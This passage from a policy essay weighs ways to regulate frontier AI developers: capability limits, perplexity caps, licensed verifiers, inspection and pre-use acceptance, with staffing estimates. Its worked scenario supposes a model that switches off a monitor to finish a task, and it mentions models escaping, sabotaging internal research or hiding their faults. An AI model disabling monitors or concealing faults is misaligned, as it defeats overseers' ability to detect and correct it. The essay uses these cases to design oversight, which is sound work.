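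Dean Ball, co-author of the paper on regulating developers, saw this danger in June 2026. OpenAI had just published a blueprint for a federal law, one day after a White House executive order on AI security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Ball thought that mostly open testing by a civilian agency would not become a licensing regime, but that the executive order raised the risk of "a de facto mandatory permitting/licensing system" by making the process classified (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). An open licensing law would at least set a test that companies and the public could see and dispute.

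### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

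This looks like acceptance, except that nobody has the job of accepting. As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), read it as a way of saying there are no limits. It is also unclear how much regulation OpenAI would tolerate. In September, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Still, OpenAI says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which gives it an honest reason to want rules that bind its rivals too.

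The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first and longest stage of training. If the model gives probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over all words, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a measure that companies could share. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought it a much better guide than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing.

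In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes them with examples.

Loss from the first stage of training doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A company could also change its training to raise the measured loss without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage would also push companies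 to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Vladimir Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time about half as fast as the best ones did. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

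Kaplan's objections apply equally to a law that used perplexity to decide when officials must examine a model. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers but harder to measure. Anthropic had recently relied mainly on a flawed staff survey to measure the speedup in AI research.

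### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield proposes a market in regulation. The government would set required results, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private bodies to make sure that companies achieve them. Each company would choose and pay one of these bodies, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. Private bodies could pay enough to hire experts, and would have a reason to find cheaper ways of checking. California's SB 813 (2025) proposed a version of this. As introduced, the bill would have given a developer certified by an approved private body a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models.

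According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, Ball proposed a similar scheme as a temporary arrangement, with few restrictions on the private bodies beyond periodic reviews of their licences.

The main objection is that verifiers would depend on the companies that hired them, as Gujarat's auditors did. They would compete on price, speed and how little trouble they caused. The government could detect a lenient verifier only by repeating some of its work, and if officials can do that well, the case for hiring verifiers is weaker. SB 813's defence against lawsuits would have made a bad certificate more serious, because an injured person might have had nobody to sue.

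A single compulsory body would at least stop companies from choosing whichever body suits them. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute, which thinks government agencies are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, cites as a precedent the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers. But that authority oversees thousands of firms, so none of them can easily dominate it. An AI body with ten members would get most of its money and expertise from two or three of them, and it seems unlikely to tell its largest member to shut down a model.

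### Doubts about gatekeeping

Some researchers doubt that governments should put so much effort into deciding which models to allow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about superintelligence, opposed licences for powerful AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025. They argued that such controls are hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies, and leave society badly prepared when they fail.

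Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep much of this view but take rapid progress more seriously. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even after a dangerous model has reached people who would misuse it. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected part of AI safety. Bommasani, who has joined Kapoor and Narayanan here, is first author of the California report.

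Their argument is persuasive about misuse. If a criminal can download a comparable model a few months later, licensing the first company delays misuse by those few months at most. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and defenders could use the months to repair their software.

The argument for resilience is less persuasive about internal use. A new model can first escape or sabotage research inside the company that built it, which is also the only place where anyone can prevent this. Resilience would help the rest of society cope with an escape, but someone still has to ask whether the company's monitors work.

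### One model under four regimes

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and lets its staff start using it for coding and research the same day. On 1 April an engineer notices that the model has switched off a monitor to finish a task. The company trains the model further, puts the corrected version into use on 15 April and releases it to the public on 1 May.

| Model | What the regulator knows on 1 March | What it knows on 1 May | What it can stop |
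|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Nothing | Nothing, unless an inspector has visited or an employee has complained | Nothing beforehand; it can act on a violation after finding it |
| Submission, due at release | Nothing | Whatever is in a report that has just arrived | Nothing through the filing; it needs separate powers |
| Examination, starting at internal use | The developer's argument, which it hasn't read | Its assessors' opinion of the March version | Internal use or release, if it finds a serious deficiency |
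| Acceptance before release | Nothing, unless the developer has applied early | The argument for the version it has accepted | Release only |
| Acceptance before internal use | The argument, which it has finished reading | The same, plus any changes the developer reported | Internal use and release |

Under record-keeping, the regulator will probably learn nothing in time, but an inspector who happened to visit on 10 April would learn more than anyone else in the table. The inspector could read the log from 1 April, ask the engineer what happened and check whether the monitor was running again.

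Under the submission model, a law could also require a summary of internal risks every three months, as California does. If the schedule is unrelated to when the developer finishes its models, there is a one-in-three chance that no summary falls due in the two months before a release. A summary due on 31 March would describe a model that had behaved well up to that date.

Examination lets the regulator form an informed opinion before release. Four assessors could spend 300 hours on the report in two weeks, ask questions, and send their conclusions by mid-April. By then the company is using a different version. If the retraining requires a new examination, the release may slip by a month. Otherwise, the public gets a model that nobody outside the company has examined. The law would also have to make the company tell the assessors about the monitor on 1 April, because they need that information.

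Of the arrangements in the table, only acceptance before internal use prevents the incident of 1 April, and only if the assessors spot the danger. If the company applied on 1 March and the assessors had 90 days to decide, the answer might not come until 30 May, four weeks after the planned release. The company could apply during training instead, but then it would be describing a model it hadn't been able to test. Acceptance could also delay the correction of 15 April, much as slow approvals in England left dangerous cladding on people's homes.

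A much shorter wait may be possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Manton Reece, *Today's AI safety posts*, 2026). Two weeks is too short for a full safety case, but in that time assessors could read the test results, interview staff and decide whether they need more time.

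### How many assessors?

The earlier figures for chemical and offshore reviews give a rough estimate of the work. If ten developers each filed five documents a year, and each document took 300 hours to assess, the total would be 15,000 hours a year. An assessor has about 1,500 hours a year for this after leave, training and meetings, so the work would take about ten people. At the £332 an hour that HSE charges offshore companies, it would cost about £5 million a year, or £500,000 for each developer. That is a little over 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that California classes as large.

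The 300 hours are the top of HSE's range for a new offshore safety case, and an AI review could take several times as long. American officials spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review of a medical device. HSE's assessors mostly read documents, which they can compare with decades of engineering standards. People assessing AI would often have to run tests, and would first have to work out whether those tests measure the right thing. Five documents may also be too few for a company that produces a stronger internal model every month or two.

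| Documents from each developer | Hours for each | Total for ten developers | Full-time assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 15,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 300 | 30,000 | 20 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 60,000 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 120,000 | 80 |

An agency with eighty assessors would still be small, so the total hours are not a reason to avoid examining everything. Timing is a bigger problem. Finishing a 300-hour review in two weeks takes about four people, so reviewing filings from three developers in the same fortnight would take twelve, more than the whole staff in the first row. A regulator that promises quick answers therefore needs enough staff for busy periods, and some of them will have little to do at other times.

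It also has to find them, and most people who could do this work could earn far more at the companies they would assess. Using AI to search the evidence might save assessors a lot of time. But the best models for this come from the companies under review, and a model that might hide its own faults is a poor choice for checking a report about those faults.

### A combined design

Since each model handles a different part of the problem, a law could use all four, and leave most documents at the company.

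The developer would keep detailed records, including test results, logs of what its models did internally, and a note of who approved each decision. Inspectors could read these records at the developer's premises without notice. The developer would submit its framework and any changes to it, and notify the regulator on the first day staff use a substantially stronger model.

The regulator would then examine any model that clearly surpassed every model it had already examined on at least one of several measures, so that a company couldn't avoid examination by lowering one score. A serious incident, or the removal of a safeguard on which an earlier report relied, would also trigger an examination. The regulator would also pick some changes at random from those the company considered minor. It would have a fixed time to reply, and could stop the use of a model if it found a serious deficiency.

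The developer would need the regulator's acceptance only for a few steps that are both very dangerous and hard to reverse. One is publishing the weights of a model that gives real help with biological weapons. Another might be letting models improve their successors without a person checking the work. Companies might object less than expected to needing acceptance for the second step, since Kaplan writes that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight.

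In the example, the regulator would hear about the model on 1 March and start a short examination. During the examination, staff could use the model for ordinary coding but not for building its successor. The company would report the disabled monitor in April and correct the model at once, and the correction would be checked afterwards. The release on 1 May could go ahead unless the regulator had found something serious.

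The workload would be manageable. Suppose the regulator spends 100 hours on each of ten frameworks, 600 hours on each of 20 examinations, 1,200 hours on each of two acceptance decisions, and 1,000 hours a year inspecting each of the ten companies, which is what OSHA spent on each refinery. The total is 25,400 hours, or about 17 people. These numbers are guesses, but a government could afford twice as many staff.

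The triggers are the weakest part. A developer can overlook a danger, as Williams did, if a model has learned something nobody tested for. Random checks would find some of these cases. A developer could also keep a model just under the trigger to avoid an examination. Lowering a model's test score doesn't necessarily make it safer, whereas a chemical firm that keeps its stocks below a threshold does reduce the danger.

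Acceptance has a different weakness. It applies where the stakes are highest and the standards are poorest. There is no agreed test for whether unsupervised AI research is safe, so officials would either refuse every application or rely on the applicant's own experts. Refusal is probably the better default while the science is this weak, but a law that refuses by default is a ban with a procedure for lifting it, and its supporters should defend it as one.

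A busy agency may also neglect inspection, because examinations and acceptance decisions have deadlines and applicants waiting for them, while nobody complains about a missed inspection. The law could reserve a fixed share of staff time for inspection, which would also help assessors find out whether the reports they had passed were true.

The design would also apply only within the country that adopts it. A national regulator can keep a foreign company's product out of its market, but can't inspect the company's internal models or stop people from downloading weights it has published elsewhere. A developer could move its riskiest work to a country with weaker rules, and the regulator might then know less about that work than before.
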